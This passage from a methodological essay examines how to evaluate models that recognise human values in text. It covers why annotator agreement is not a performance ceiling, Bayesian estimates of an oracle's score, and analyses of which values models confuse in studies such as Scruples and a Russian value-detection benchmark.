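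An accurate prediction of the spread can still lead to better single answers. Suppose a newspaper wants to flag arguments that appeal to security so that an editor can check the facts. The system predicts that 20% of readers will see such an appeal in the multi-party argument. It should flag the argument if missing an appeal that a reader sees does more than four times as much harm as flagging one that a reader does not see. With only the hard label "universalism", the system would not flag it. A soft label can support decisions that weigh these two errors in many different ways, whereas a majority vote is the right rule for only some of them.

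Per-annotator predictions are less of a problem for a personal assistant or a social media feed, which serves one user at a time and can give different users different answers. A public institution usually has to treat everyone alike, so it needs a rule for choosing among readings of which value is at stake, and no measure of agreement with individuals provides that rule.

### Copying a reader's mistakes

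A harder objection is that a model can earn a high score by reproducing people's errors. If a model learns Ben's overly broad use of "achievement" and applies it to the multi-party argument, it gets full marks for him under per-annotator scoring. Scoring against soft labels similarly rewards a model for predicting random slips. In the slipping population, where 20% of answers are accidental, a model that correctly predicts that all readers see tradition has a Manhattan distance of 0.4, while one that also predicts the slips scores a perfect 0.

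How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Epstein and colleagues want social media platforms to understand which values a user perceives in a post, so that feeds can reflect what the user cares about. For that purpose, the model should predict Ben's reading even though it is mistaken. But his reading would be the wrong target for a study of whether politicians appeal to achievement more than they used to. Predicting individual readings could also help advertisers tailor value-based persuasion to each reader, a risk Epstein and colleagues acknowledge.

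Some readings may be unsuitable as targets even when they are sincere and stable. Lo and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work on hate speech. Researchers might learn something from how white supremacists label it, but a moderation system trained to reproduce those labels would harm the people it should protect. Their framework measures how well a model fits each person, but developers still have to decide which people it should fit.

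Researchers can remove some mistakes before scoring, for example by correcting for slips or keeping only labels that annotators still defend on review, as in VariErr. Ben would defend his label, though, so it would pass both checks. To find out whether a model understands achievement or has only learned how Ben uses the word, researchers would also have to compare its answers with the definition.

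## Estimating the highest score a model could reach

A score of 75% may be poor, or it may be close to the best that any model could get on the same labels. To know which, researchers need to estimate the highest possible score. A model can agree with annotators more often than the annotators agree with one another, so their agreement rate isn't an upper limit, although many researchers use it as one.

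### Why agreement is not a ceiling

Suppose 80% of a population says a text expresses tradition and 20% says it doesn't. Two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.68. An oracle, a hypothetical model with access to how the population labels each text, would always answer "yes". It would match a random person with probability 0.80, which is higher than the agreement between two people because the oracle never gives the minority answer. If the reference label were instead the majority vote of three random people, the oracle would match it with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

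| Reference label | Expected score of another person | Expected score of the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Majority of three annotators | 0.74 | 0.896 |
| Majority of five annotators | 0.77 | 0.942 |

The text and its readers are the same in every row. Extra annotators only make the reference label more predictable.

The same reasoning works for any number of answers. Suppose a large population divides over the multi-party argument as the ten invented annotators did. Two random people then agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, while an oracle that answers "universalism" matches a random person with probability 0.50. The sum of squares is an average of the three shares, weighted by the shares themselves, so it cannot exceed the largest share, which is the oracle's score. The agreement rate is therefore the lowest possible ceiling on accuracy against single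 annotators.

The oracle's score also can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate, because the square of the largest share is one of the terms in the sum. Both limits hold for averages over many texts too. In the Russian study, two annotators chose the same value on 62.4% of texts, so the best possible model would match one annotator's label on between 62% and 79% of them.

For yes/no labels, the upper limit is tighter:

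highest possible ceiling = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If every text divides people 80/20, the agreement rate is 68% and the ceiling is 80%. The agreement rate would also be 68% if people were unanimous about 36% of the texts and evenly divided over the rest, but the ceiling would then be only 68%. An agreement rate therefore gives a range for the ceiling. Pairs of annotators agreed on 85.5% of judgements about care in the Twitter collection of moral foundations, so the ceiling there is between 85.5% and 92.1%. In the news collection they agreed on 66.5%, so the ceiling is between 66.5% and 78.7%.

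### Models that beat agreement

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to find the source of the claim that agreement between annotators limits how well a machine can perform. They quote six papers that assert it, some by prominent researchers, and none cites any evidence. A professional literature search service found no source either.

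They then looked for counterexamples and found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. One task was detecting lies in real trials, where people did only slightly better than chance. In a competition on clinical notes, many systems scored at least as high as the agreement between two annotators. A few also scored higher than the agreement between an annotator and the adjudicator who settled the final labels, which is a harder test.

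Because Boguslav and Cohen searched for such cases, their count shows that a model's score can exceed annotator agreement, but not how often this happens. Most of the comparisons are also between a model's F1 score and an agreement coefficient such as kappa. The two are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark names in a text, but they can differ otherwise. When Ana and Ben each found a value in 50 of 100 texts and disagreed about six, their kappa was 0.88. A model that copied Ben's labels would have an F1 of 0.94 against Ana's, and would seem to agree with Ana more than Ben does.

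Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same measure for people and models in a simulation. Each item had a number, and two artificial annotators were more likely to label the item "yes" when the number was higher. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items and all of 100 test items. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels and then labelled the test items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the two annotators. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model against the annotators and 0.16 between the annotators.

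The model did better because it always gave the more likely answer, whereas each annotator sometimes gave the less likely one. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the simulation also describes one person labelling the test items twice. A model can therefore also score higher than people's agreement with their own earlier answers.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They varied how readily each annotator said "yes", how consistent the annotators were, and how much they relied on information the model lacked. In half the runs they also made the model's answers partly random. The model's score was higher than the annotators' agreement with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. In the other eight, the annotators used information the model lacked, and in seven of those the model's answers were also partly random. Differences between the annotators increased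 the model's advantage, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

Real models often lack information. A language model that misses irony may score well below the agreement rate, as many older systems did. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) took as its main hypothesis that annotators' agreement sets a ceiling on model scores. It reported three datasets on which the classifier came close to that agreement and three on which a gap remained. These results are just as consistent with weak models as with a true ceiling. Agreement and model scores also tend to rise and fall together because both are lower on hard tasks. *SemClinBr*, a paper on a collection of Portuguese clinical notes, quotes an earlier team's more accurate view that agreement is "an indication of how hard a recognition task is".

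The mistake can be expensive if it leads researchers to collect new data. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, which tests whether models judge the similarity of words as people do. Its creators collected new ratings partly because models had reached the agreement rate on older tests, which they took to mean that those tests left models no room to improve.

### Splitting the annotators or leaving one out

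Researchers who have several labels per text can measure split-half agreement. They divide the annotators of each text into two random groups, take each group's majority label and count how often the two labels match. They repeat this with many random divisions and average the results.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UrbanAlign*, applied this method to people's judgements of which of two street scenes looks safer, livelier or more beautiful. With 100 random divisions, split-half agreement ranged from 78.4% to 86.7% across six qualities. For safety, split-half agreement was 81.6%, and their system matched people's judgements on 81.8% of pairs. They concluded that the category was "fully solved within the noise margin".

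The evidence is much weaker than that. The 81.8% comes from only 49 pairs of images, with a 95% interval from 69% to 92%. It also leaves out pairs that people called equal. The human figure seems to include them, because its kappa of 0.674 implies chance agreement of about 0.44, which is too low for a task with only two answers. With those pairs included, the system's accuracy was about 77%.

Even with perfect data, split-half agreement would underestimate the ceiling, because each half's majority label has its own random error and comparing the halves includes both errors. If six people from an 80/20 population form two groups of three, the groups' majority labels match with probability 0.81, but an oracle that knows the population's majority label matches either group's label with probability 0.896. By the square-root rule, if split-half agreement were 81.6%, the ceiling for matching one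 half's label would be somewhere between about 82% and 90%.

Researchers can also leave out one annotator at a time, compare that person's label with the combined label of the others, and average the results. This estimates how well a typical person does at the model's task, but it doesn't estimate a ceiling. In the 80/20 population, a person matches the majority of three others with probability 0.74, compared with 0.896 for the oracle.

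The reference should exclude the person's own label. If the person were one of the three who voted, the probability of a match would rise from 0.74 to 0.84, because their own vote would help decide the reference label. Researchers should also score the model against the same reduced sets of labels. Otherwise the model's reference would include one more annotator, making it easier to match.

### Estimating the oracle from the votes

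Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, estimate the oracle's score directly. The difficulty is that nobody knows the true shares for a text. If three annotators all say "yes", perhaps everybody would, or perhaps 80% of people would and the three happened to be among them. Their method, called BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus), averages over the possibilities:

- shares for a text: p ~ Dirichlet(α)
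- votes from N annotators: Y ~ Multinomial(p, N)
- estimated ceiling: the average of score(p, Y), with p drawn from Dirichlet(α̂ + Y)

A Dirichlet distribution describes which splits of opinion are common in a dataset. It has one parameter for each answer, and together these make up α. Small parameters mean that most texts are nearly unanimous, and large ones mean that most texts divide people in similar proportions. The calculation has three steps:

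1. Find the α that best explains the votes on all the texts. This estimate is α̂.
2. For each text, add its votes to α̂ and draw a possible set of true shares from the resulting distribution.
3. Treat those shares as the oracle's prediction and score it against the actual labels. Repeat thousands of times and average.

Suppose α̂ is 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Three "yes" votes change these numbers to 5 and 1, so the estimated share of "yes" is 5/6, or 83%, rather than 100%. In about 97% of draws, more than half of the population would say "yes", so the oracle answers "yes" and matches the majority label. In the other 3%, it answers "no" and does not match. If the votes had been two to one, the numbers would be 4 and 2, and the oracle would match the majority label in only 81% of draws. The estimated ceiling is the average of these match rates over the dataset.

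The method works with most metrics and needs several labels per text. In simulations where Lourie and colleagues knew the oracle's true score, the estimate was off by at most 1.1% for accuracy. For F1, it was off by 0.6% in data like theirs and by 3.1% with only three annotators per text, the number ValueEval has.

BEST assumes that annotators vote independently, that the true shares roughly follow a Dirichlet distribution, and that the number of votes on a text is unrelated to what people think of it. The simulations tested only the second assumption, by using a more complicated distribution, and the errors stayed small. If annotators copy one another or share a misleading guideline, their votes agree more than independent judgements would, and the estimated ceiling is too high.

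### The Scruples anecdotes

The best-known use of BEST concerns verdicts rather than value recognition. Lourie and colleagues collected 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users vote that the poster, the other person, everybody or nobody is in the wrong, or ask for more information. The dataset has 626,714 judgements, with a median of eight per anecdote.

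Forum voters nearly all agree about some anecdotes and split almost evenly on others. When someone asked about towing a car whose owner had already been told he couldn't park there, 14 of 15 voters blamed the owner. But seven voters blamed a man for keeping quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife, and eight did not. No model could reliably predict which side would win a vote that close.

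The table gives F1 averaged over the possible verdicts. It includes a second dataset from the same project, in which annotators judged which of two briefly described actions was less ethical.

| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequencies only, without reading the text | 0.161 | 0.342 |
| Best of the models tested | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Estimated oracle | 0.707 | 0.846 |

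Using the human score as the ceiling would underestimate what a model could in principle reach. On the anecdotes, the human score was 0.490 and the ceiling was about 0.71. On the pairs of actions, the gap was only four points. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, which are tiny by current standards, so their scores are a historical baseline and not evidence of what models can do now. Lourie and colleagues interpreted the contrast between the two datasets as a sign that these models had more trouble with complicated stories than with basic ethical judgements.

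The independence assumption is doubtful because users can read earlier comments before they vote, although the forum displays them below the reply form. The researchers counted only direct replies to the original post, which excludes votes cast in the middle of an argument but not votes influenced by earlier comments. If many votes were influenced this way, 0.707 is too high.

The estimate of 0.707 could also be too low, because the oracle, despite having perfect information, always gives the most popular verdict, which isn't always the best strategy for F1. If each of 100 texts has a 40% chance of carrying the label "tradition", the oracle answers "no" every time, finds none of the positive cases and has an F1 of 0. A model that always answers "yes" finds all of them with a precision of 0.4, for an F1 of 0.57. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of strategy is not optimal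 for every metric.

### Comparing a model and a person on different targets

A model can also appear to outperform people because researchers compare it with the raters' average but compare the raters with each other. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigQual-Bench*, asked 16 people to rate 1,200 figures from computer science papers on scales from 1 to 10, with at least three raters per figure. Their best system came within one point of the average rating on 93.4% of figures, while two raters came within one point of each other on 71.5%.

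The researchers call the second number a human ceiling, but they warn that the two rates measure different things. An average of three ratings varies less than a single rating, so it is easier to predict. Most of the figures also had similar ratings. A program that ignored the figure and always guessed the overall mean, 8.13, would have come within one point of the average rating 87.9% of the time. Its typical error would have been 0.57 points, less than a person's typical distance of 0.70 from the other raters, so this comparison would rank the program above people at judging figures.

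A rough estimate of the ceiling assumes that the raters' errors follow the same bell curve on every figure. For two raters to come within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, the standard deviation of one rater's error must be about 0.66 points. The error in an average of three ratings would then have a standard deviation of about 0.38 points, and an oracle that knew how the whole population would rate each figure would come within one point of that average about 99% of the time. The bell curve is a simplification, but the estimate suggests that 93.4%, which looked superhuman, is some way below the ceiling.

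Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both the model and individual people by their distance from the consensus. Comparing both with single raters would also be fair.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh made the second kind of comparison in one of their checks on automated judges. On advice that more than one person had rated, weighted kappa was 0.21 between the judge and a person, and 0.10 between two people. Weighted kappa treats a large difference on the scale as a worse disagreement than a small one. The comparison is fair, but it concerns whether the stated reasons logically support the recommendation. Participants had explicit instructions to ignore whether they agreed with the values behind the advice.

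At 0.21, the judge may still have room to improve. If two people's ratings correlate at r, a perfect estimate of the average rating would correlate with one person's ratings at about √r. If we treat kappa as a correlation, which is only approximately right, the ceiling is about 0.32. The low agreement between people mostly indicates that one person's rating of logical quality is a very unreliable reference.

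The judge's ratings of values correlate with people's at 0.48, but there is no matching figure for the correlation between two people's ratings. The highest correlation a model could reach depends heavily on that figure. If it were 0.23, the ceiling would be 0.48, and the judge would already have reached it. If it were 0.50, the ceiling would be 0.71, and the judge would miss much of what readers agree on.

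### Why dividing by the ceiling misleads

Dividing a model's score by the ceiling is not a reliable way to estimate its accuracy with the noise removed. Suppose that each text in a dataset either expresses tradition or doesn't, and that each annotator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three annotators is then right with probability 0.896. If a model scores 0.75 against this reference, dividing gives 0.75 / 0.896 = 0.84.

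That is too high, because the model gains points when it and the reference are both wrong. With two possible answers, two wrong answers always match. If the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, then

score = accuracy × 0.896 + (1 − accuracy) × 0.104

and therefore

accuracy = (0.75 − 0.104) / (0.896 − 0.104) = 0.82.

The two-point error grows as models get worse. A model that flips a coin scores 0.50 against any reference on such a task. Dividing by 0.896 would give an estimated accuracy of 0.56, while the correct formula gives 0.50.

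The corrected figure depends heavily on whether the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. Both may misread the same sarcastic post, especially if the model learned from similar labels. In the worst case, the model repeats every mistake in the reference, and a score of 0.75 means a true accuracy of 0.65. In the best case, the model is right wherever the reference is wrong, and its true accuracy is 0.85. The score alone can't narrow this range, so a study that reports 0.82 should state that the figure assumes independent errors.

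With ten values, two wrong answers match less often. If all mistakes were spread evenly over the nine other values, the corrected accuracy would be 0.835, almost the same as the result of dividing. But both models and people probably confuse neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, so their mistakes would match more often than if they were spread evenly.

Dividing a model's score by the estimated oracle's also overstates how well models do on F1. On the Scruples anecdotes, the baseline that didn't read the text scored 0.161, which is 23% of the oracle's score. A more informative measure would be the share of the distance from the baseline's score to the oracle's that a model covers. By that measure, the best model scored 26% and people scored 60%, whereas dividing gives them 43% and 69%.

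These corrections make sense only if the texts have a right answer. If 20% of readers sincerely see no tradition in a text, a reference label of "yes" records what most readers think, rather than being 80% or 90% correct. A model's score against that label measures how well the model predicts the majority opinion.

### What a ceiling applies to

An estimate of the best possible score applies only to one metric, one kind of reference and one pool of annotators. On the Scruples anecdotes, the estimated best score was 0.707 for F1, where higher is better, and 0.742 for cross-entropy, where lower is better, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

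The ceiling depends just as much on the kind of reference. The range of 62% to 79% for the Russian texts applies to a model that predicts one annotator's label. Chetvergov and colleagues' models matched the reference on 68.3% of texts. This doesn't show that they were close to the ceiling, which could be much higher because the reference consisted of labels on which two other models had agreed.

The highest possible score depends on who the annotators are, because some groups agree among themselves more than others. Suppose again that 90% of readers who prize success see achievement in a text, and 50% of other readers do. The best possible accuracy against single annotators is 0.90 if all the annotators come from the first group, 0.50 if they all come from the second, and 0.70 if half come from each. A team could raise the highest possible score, and probably its model's actual score, just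 by recruiting annotators who agree more with each other.

A score well above the estimated ceiling suggests that the comparison is flawed. The annotators may not have voted independently, or the model's answers may have helped determine the reference, as in Skorski and Landowska's study of moral foundations. The model may also have had information about individual annotators that the oracle in the estimate lacked.

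That last possibility is useful for finding out what kind of disagreement remains. A model that scores 0.80 against single annotators from an 80/20 population has reached the ceiling for a model without information about individual annotators, whether the other 20% of answers are slips or sincere readings. If the same people say "no" every time, a model given their identities could score 1.0, but that information wouldn't help it predict random slips. The oracle that scored only 0.73 on toxic comments predicted the same answer for every annotator of a comment, so its score also doesn't show how much of the disagreement a personalised model could predict.

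Reaching the ceiling doesn't show whether the gap between the ceiling and a perfect score comes from noise or lasting disagreement. To find out, researchers need repeated labels from the same annotators or predictions of each annotator's labels. Even if the gap were entirely lasting disagreement, it would not be evidence for value pluralism.

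## Finding model errors that human disagreement does not explain

When a model scores below the ceiling, disagreement among annotators can't account for the whole shortfall. The ceiling does not identify which answers are wrong, though. Researchers can look for them with four checks, best made in this order:

1. Score the model separately on texts that people agree about.
2. Check whether any annotator gave the model's answer.
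3. See whether the model's errors run mostly in one direction.
4. Compare the values that the model confuses with the values that people confuse.

### Texts that people agree about

If a model made mistakes only where readers disagree, it would make almost none where they agree. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) checked this on a related task in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*. They used recordings of Italian speakers acting one of seven emotions, each clip judged by five listeners, and trained small classifiers to predict the listeners' most common answer.

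| Listeners' votes | Test clips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 381 | 92.3% |
| Tie for first place | 145 | 48.4% |
| One winner, with only two of the five votes | 82 | 44.0% |

The low score on ties is weak evidence of error, because a fixed rule picked one of the tied emotions as the reference label. Even a model that always chose one of two tied emotions would score only about 50%. The 7.7% of unanimous clips that the model got wrong are much stronger evidence. However, the emotions in unanimous clips are probably the easiest to recognise, so a high score on them doesn't show that the model handles subtler cases well.

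The July 2026 study of Russian texts by Chetvergov and colleagues allows the same check for values. It uses 1,000 texts, 100 for each of the ten values. The researchers tested 21 models but dropped one from the main analysis because only 57.7% of its answers were usable. On average, the other 20 put the reference label first on 68.3% of texts and in their top three on 89.2%. The two annotators of each text agreed on 62.4% of texts.

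The best model, Gemma-4-26B, ranked the reference label first on 85.9% of texts. Noisy labels therefore don't prevent a model from scoring that high, so they don't explain why the average model scored about 18 points lower.

The next table groups the texts by how many of the two annotators chose the reference label. The study reports the 70.6% figure, and the other two are calculated by subtraction from its results for larger sets of texts.

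| Annotators who chose the reference label | Texts | Average accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 611 | 70.6% |
| One | 339 | about 66% |
| Neither | 50 | about 53% |

Accuracy depends much less on human agreement here than it did for emotions. Testing only on labels that both annotators confirmed raises the average score by just 2.3 points, and the models still miss 29% of those labels. Most of the shortfall therefore does not come from labels that these annotators disputed.

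But two matching labels are only weak evidence that a text is clear. If 70% of readers would choose the reference label for a text, two random readers would both choose it 49% of the time, and five would all choose it 17% of the time. Readers must still disagree about some of the 611 texts.

### Answers that no annotator gave

In the Russian study, both annotators chose the reference label for 611 texts, so any other answer from a model was one that neither annotator gave. More than half of the models' misses were on these texts.

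An answer can lack support among the annotators and still be defensible, as "self-direction" was for the multi-party argument. If 10% of readers share a reading, two annotators will both miss it 81% of the time, ten will all miss it 35% of the time, and 30 will all miss it 4% of the time. Forcing annotators to choose one value makes the problem worse by hiding their second choices.

A model's answer can also be wrong even when an annotator gave the same one. If one annotator in ten gave it, that person may have made a mistake. Reviewing unsupported answers is safer than immediately counting them as errors. New readers could judge whether each answer is acceptable without knowing whether it came from a model or a person.

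### The test against reshuffled errors

Suppose a model often answers "benevolence" when a text expresses universalism. It may be confusing these two values in particular, or it may just answer "benevolence" too often. Chetvergov and colleagues separate the two with a simulation:

1. For each model, collect all the wrong answers and the reference values of the texts concerned.
2. Reshuffle the wrong answers among those texts. Each reference value keeps its number of errors, and each wrong label keeps its total.
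3. Repeat this 10,000 times and compare the real number of each confusion with the reshuffled numbers.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 40 of them on universalism texts, and 30 of the 100 wrong answers are "benevolence". If the wrong answers were unrelated to the texts, the model would label about 12 of the universalism texts "benevolence" (40 × 30/100). An actual count of 25 would be about twice that.

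In 50.9% of errors across the 20 models, the model chose a neighbour of the reference value on Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4% after reshuffling. It chose the directly opposite value in only 6.4% of errors, compared with 10.8% after reshuffling. Of the 90 possible ways to mistake one value for another, 16 were significantly more common than the reshuffling predicted, and eight of these recurred consistently across models. The largest excesses were tradition read as conformity and security read as power, both more than four times as common as expected.

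These results show that the models' answers weren't random, but not that people would have done better, since people presumably confuse neighbouring values most too.

The test can also miss an obvious bias. If every wrong answer a model gave were "benevolence", reshuffling would change nothing, and the test would find no excess. Researchers should therefore also count how often a model uses each label. The models in the Russian study chose universalism for 5.8% of texts and tradition for 6.7%, although each was the reference label for 10%.

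### One-way and two-way confusion

The models' errors are much more one-sided for some pairs of values than for others. The table shows how often the models assigned one value in a pair to texts whose reference label was the other.

| Pair of values | First read as second | Second read as first |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism and benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity and security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
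| Tradition and conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation and hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Texts about helping others can be ordered from those about close friends to those about all humanity, with benevolence giving way to universalism somewhere in between. If a model puts the border in the same place as the reference but judges each text imprecisely, it will make mistakes in both directions, as the models did with stimulation and hedonism. Two-way confusion therefore suggests an unclear boundary. If the model puts the border too far towards humanity, it will label many universalism texts as benevolence and rarely do the reverse, so one-way confusion suggests a bias in the model.

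A one-way bias can distort research findings even if each mistake looks small. Chetvergov and colleagues give the example of a model that reduces a demand for equal access to a story about charitable care. In a study of political speeches, that error would cause calls for equal rights to be misread as expressions of kindness.

They also examined the 62 texts on which at least half of the models shared one of six common confusions. On 23 of them, the models read universalism as benevolence, usually by treating concern for everybody as care between individuals. On 11, the models read conformity as security, naming the safety that a rule produces instead of obedience to the rule. These explanations are plausible but rest on reading the texts. Researchers could test them by changing only the beneficiary in a text, for instance from "everyone" to "my neighbours", and checking whether the model's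 answer changes when it should.

One-way confusion has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the border between the values is misplaced in the reference rather than in the model. That is less likely here, because all eight recurring confusions remained when the researchers used only the 611 texts on which both people had confirmed the label.

A more serious concern is that the annotators could consult definitions of the values throughout, whereas the models saw only the names. In everyday English, "benevolence" can mean goodwill towards anyone, but Schwartz limits it to people close to oneself. A model could therefore interpret a text about helping strangers correctly and still choose "benevolence" because the prompt didn't mention this restriction. The answer would be wrong by Schwartz's definition, but adding one sentence to the prompt might correct it. The researchers acknowledge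 that providing definitions could change which values the models confuse.

Two-way confusion can also be misleading when researchers pool several models. SOLAR-10.7B labeled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, and Granite-3.3-8B labeled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Together, the two models produced about a quarter of the pooled confusion in one direction and nearly a fifth in the other. The researchers call the boundary between hedonism and stimulation genuinely bidirectional, but part of the balance comes from averaging models with opposite biases.

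Every model classified the same texts and was scored against the same reference labels, so disagreement among annotators cannot explain why one model made a particular mistake much more often than another. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B classified 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B made most of the recurring confusions comparatively rarely.

### What people's confusions would have to show

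To confirm that a one-way confusion is a model's own error, researchers need to know how often people make the same substitution. The table gives three hypothetical results for people and what each would imply about the models' rates of 29.5% and 2.9%.

| People read universalism as benevolence | People read benevolence as universalism | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | The models follow a common human reading, or the reference is out of line with readers |
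| 15% | 15% | People find the boundary unclear, and the models settle it in one direction |
| 3% | 3% | People find the boundary clear, and the models misplace it |

Two labels per text are not enough to calculate such rates from human labels alone. If one annotator chooses "universalism" and the other "benevolence", neither label is the reference, so researchers can't tell which value was substituted for the other. With more annotators, they can compare each person's label with the majority label of the others, compare the model's label with the same majority, and count the substitutions. People and models should also receive the same definitions and form, and having people label the same texts again would show which of their confusions are slips.

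Chetvergov and colleagues have released their individual labels, which would allow a rough first estimate of how often people choose "benevolence" for texts that the existing reference labels universalism. These texts have 200 human labels. If 10% of them were "benevolence", the margin of error would be about four percentage points, small enough to distinguish people from the models. Across all ten values, 21.9% of human labels differed from the reference. If the rate were the same for universalism, people would choose "benevolence" less often than the models even if every differing label were "benevolence". But universalism was the hardest value for the models, and it may be harder than average for people too.

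To compare human and model confusions, Giordano and colleagues listed the ten pairs of emotions that listeners confused most, relative to the emotion each speaker had been asked to act, and the ten that each model confused most. Models trained on the full spread of listeners' votes shared an average of 7.3 pairs with people, and models trained on the acted emotion shared 6.6. Seven emotions form only 21 pairs, so two random lists would share 4.8 on average. The models' errors therefore resemble people's, though less closely than an overlap of 73% suggests. The comparison also ignores direction, so it would miss a model that always mistook fear for sadness when people mistook each for the other equally often.

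Expert labels could provide similar data for values. In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) had 66 experts annotate news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Even after training, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.55 for the ten values and 0.49 for the list of 19. When a passage promised more qualified drivers to get children to school safely, one expert labelled it universal concern and the other societal security. A model that chose either value would agree with one of the experts, whichever label the project finally adopted. Comparing a model's confusions with those of annotators therefore requires the labels recorded before curators settle the disagreements.

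A coarser method is to check whether models do worst on the values that people disagree about most. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, compared GPT-4 with three experts on 1,000 posts and concluded that GPT-4 tended to disagree with the experts where they disagreed with one another. Across the ten values, the correlation between the experts' kappa and GPT-4's F1 score is about 0.66, but it falls to about 0.33 without benevolence, which has the highest kappa and the highest F1. The experts agreed fairly well about hedonism (kappa 0.60), yet GPT-4's F1 was only 0.34. Values like this deserve a closer look because disagreement among the experts is unlikely to explain the low score.

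### Did the design favour the models?

The reference labels in the Russian study came from models. ValueLlama first labelled 70,649 texts, and GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 43,165 of them. Their labels matched on 14,516 texts, about a third of those both models labelled. For each value, Chetvergov and colleagues kept the 100 highest-scoring texts from this group and limited how many came from any one source.

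This procedure could favour the tested models because it removes texts that are difficult for models and can count a mistake that models share as the correct answer. On the 50 texts where neither person chose the reference label, the tested models chose it about 53% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. Both people may have been wrong about some of these texts, but it is also likely that the tested models interpret texts similarly to the two models that chose the labels.

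Scoring only the 611 texts that both people confirmed avoids most of the shared mistakes. The difficult texts are still missing, however, so 70.6% may overstate how well these models would recognise values in ordinary writing. On the other hand, the lack of definitions in the prompt may have lowered the score. A fairer design would draw texts at random, have several people label them before any model does, and give the models the same guide as the people.

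Milkova and Rudnev provide a partial check because their reference labels came from human experts. In both their study and the one by Chetvergov and colleagues, models assigned too much text to openness to change, the group that contains self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. In the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, the models overstated the share of openness by 4.9 percentage points and understated that of conservation by 3.0. In Milkova and Rudnev's study, GPT-4 labelled 9.8% of the cases that experts had placed in the other three groups as openness. It placed 4.2% of the experts' openness cases in a different group. The shift toward openness therefore isn't just a result of letting models choose the reference labels, though both studies used Russian texts.

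A consistent difference between a model's labels and the experts' may also reflect a coherent reading of the posts. The experts labelled posts about wanting to be healthy as conservation because they assumed the writers feared illness, while GPT-4 seemed to treat the posts as being about fitness and self-improvement. Milkova and Rudnev describe GPT-4's labels as an alternative but coherent interpretation. Their later paper, *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (2026), turns recurring errors into rules for which labels an expert should check. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, because a one-way confusion between values identifies labels worth checking even before anyone has established who is right.

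### Partial credit for neighbouring values

Researchers can give a model partial credit for a wrong answer that lies near the reference value on Schwartz's circle. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, define the distance between two of the 19 values as

distance = (2/19) × number of steps along the shorter way round

With ten values, the multiplier is 2/10, so a neighbour is at a distance of 0.2 and an opposite value is at a distance of 1. Subtracting the distance from 1 gives a credit of 0.8 for a neighbour and 0 for an opposite value.

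Suppose two models each label 100 universalism texts and 100 benevolence texts. Model C labels 30 of the universalism texts as benevolence and makes no other mistakes. Model D makes 15 mistakes in each direction.

| | Accuracy | Score with partial credit | Texts labelled universalism | Texts labelled benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 85% | 97% | 70 | 130 |
| Model D | 85% | 97% | 100 | 100 |

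Both measures rate the models as equal, although only Model D reports the right balance between the two values. The accuracy score at least shows a 15-point gap to investigate, whereas a score of 97% on the other measure suggests there is hardly anything to find.

In the Russian study, this credit for neighbouring values alone would raise the average score from 68.3% to about 81%. On the universalism texts, where the confusion is most lopsided, the models' score would rise from 47.5% to at least 71%, nearly twice the average gain.

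Counting an answer as correct if the reference label is among the model's top three has the same weakness. When the models ranked a neighbouring value first, the reference label was second or third 87.5% of the time. Chetvergov and colleagues interpret this as unstable ranking of close alternatives. That description fits stimulation and hedonism, but a model that nearly always ranks benevolence above universalism has a consistent bias.

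An average distance can also hide a shift in one direction. Milkova and Rudnev calculated where each set of labels for a post fell on the circle. The average distance between GPT-4 and the experts was 0.40, on a scale where neighbouring values are 0.31 apart and opposite values are 1 apart. That average is only a little more than the distance between neighbouring values, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 leaned towards openness to change in the same data.

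Yeste and Rosso used the circle to make predictions rather than to grade them. Their program adjusts the labels chosen from a trained classifier's probabilities, with a small bonus for choosing neighbouring values together and a penalty for choosing opposite ones. It changed the labels on about 2.5% of sentences. They chose the settings to keep F1 steady, and it stayed at 0.29. Their combined measure of how well the labels fit the circle improved from 0.563 to 0.548, where lower is better. When they put the values in a random order, the measure hardly changed, so the improvement depended on Schwartz's order. Because the fit improved while F1 did not, a better score for closeness need not reflect better recognition of values.

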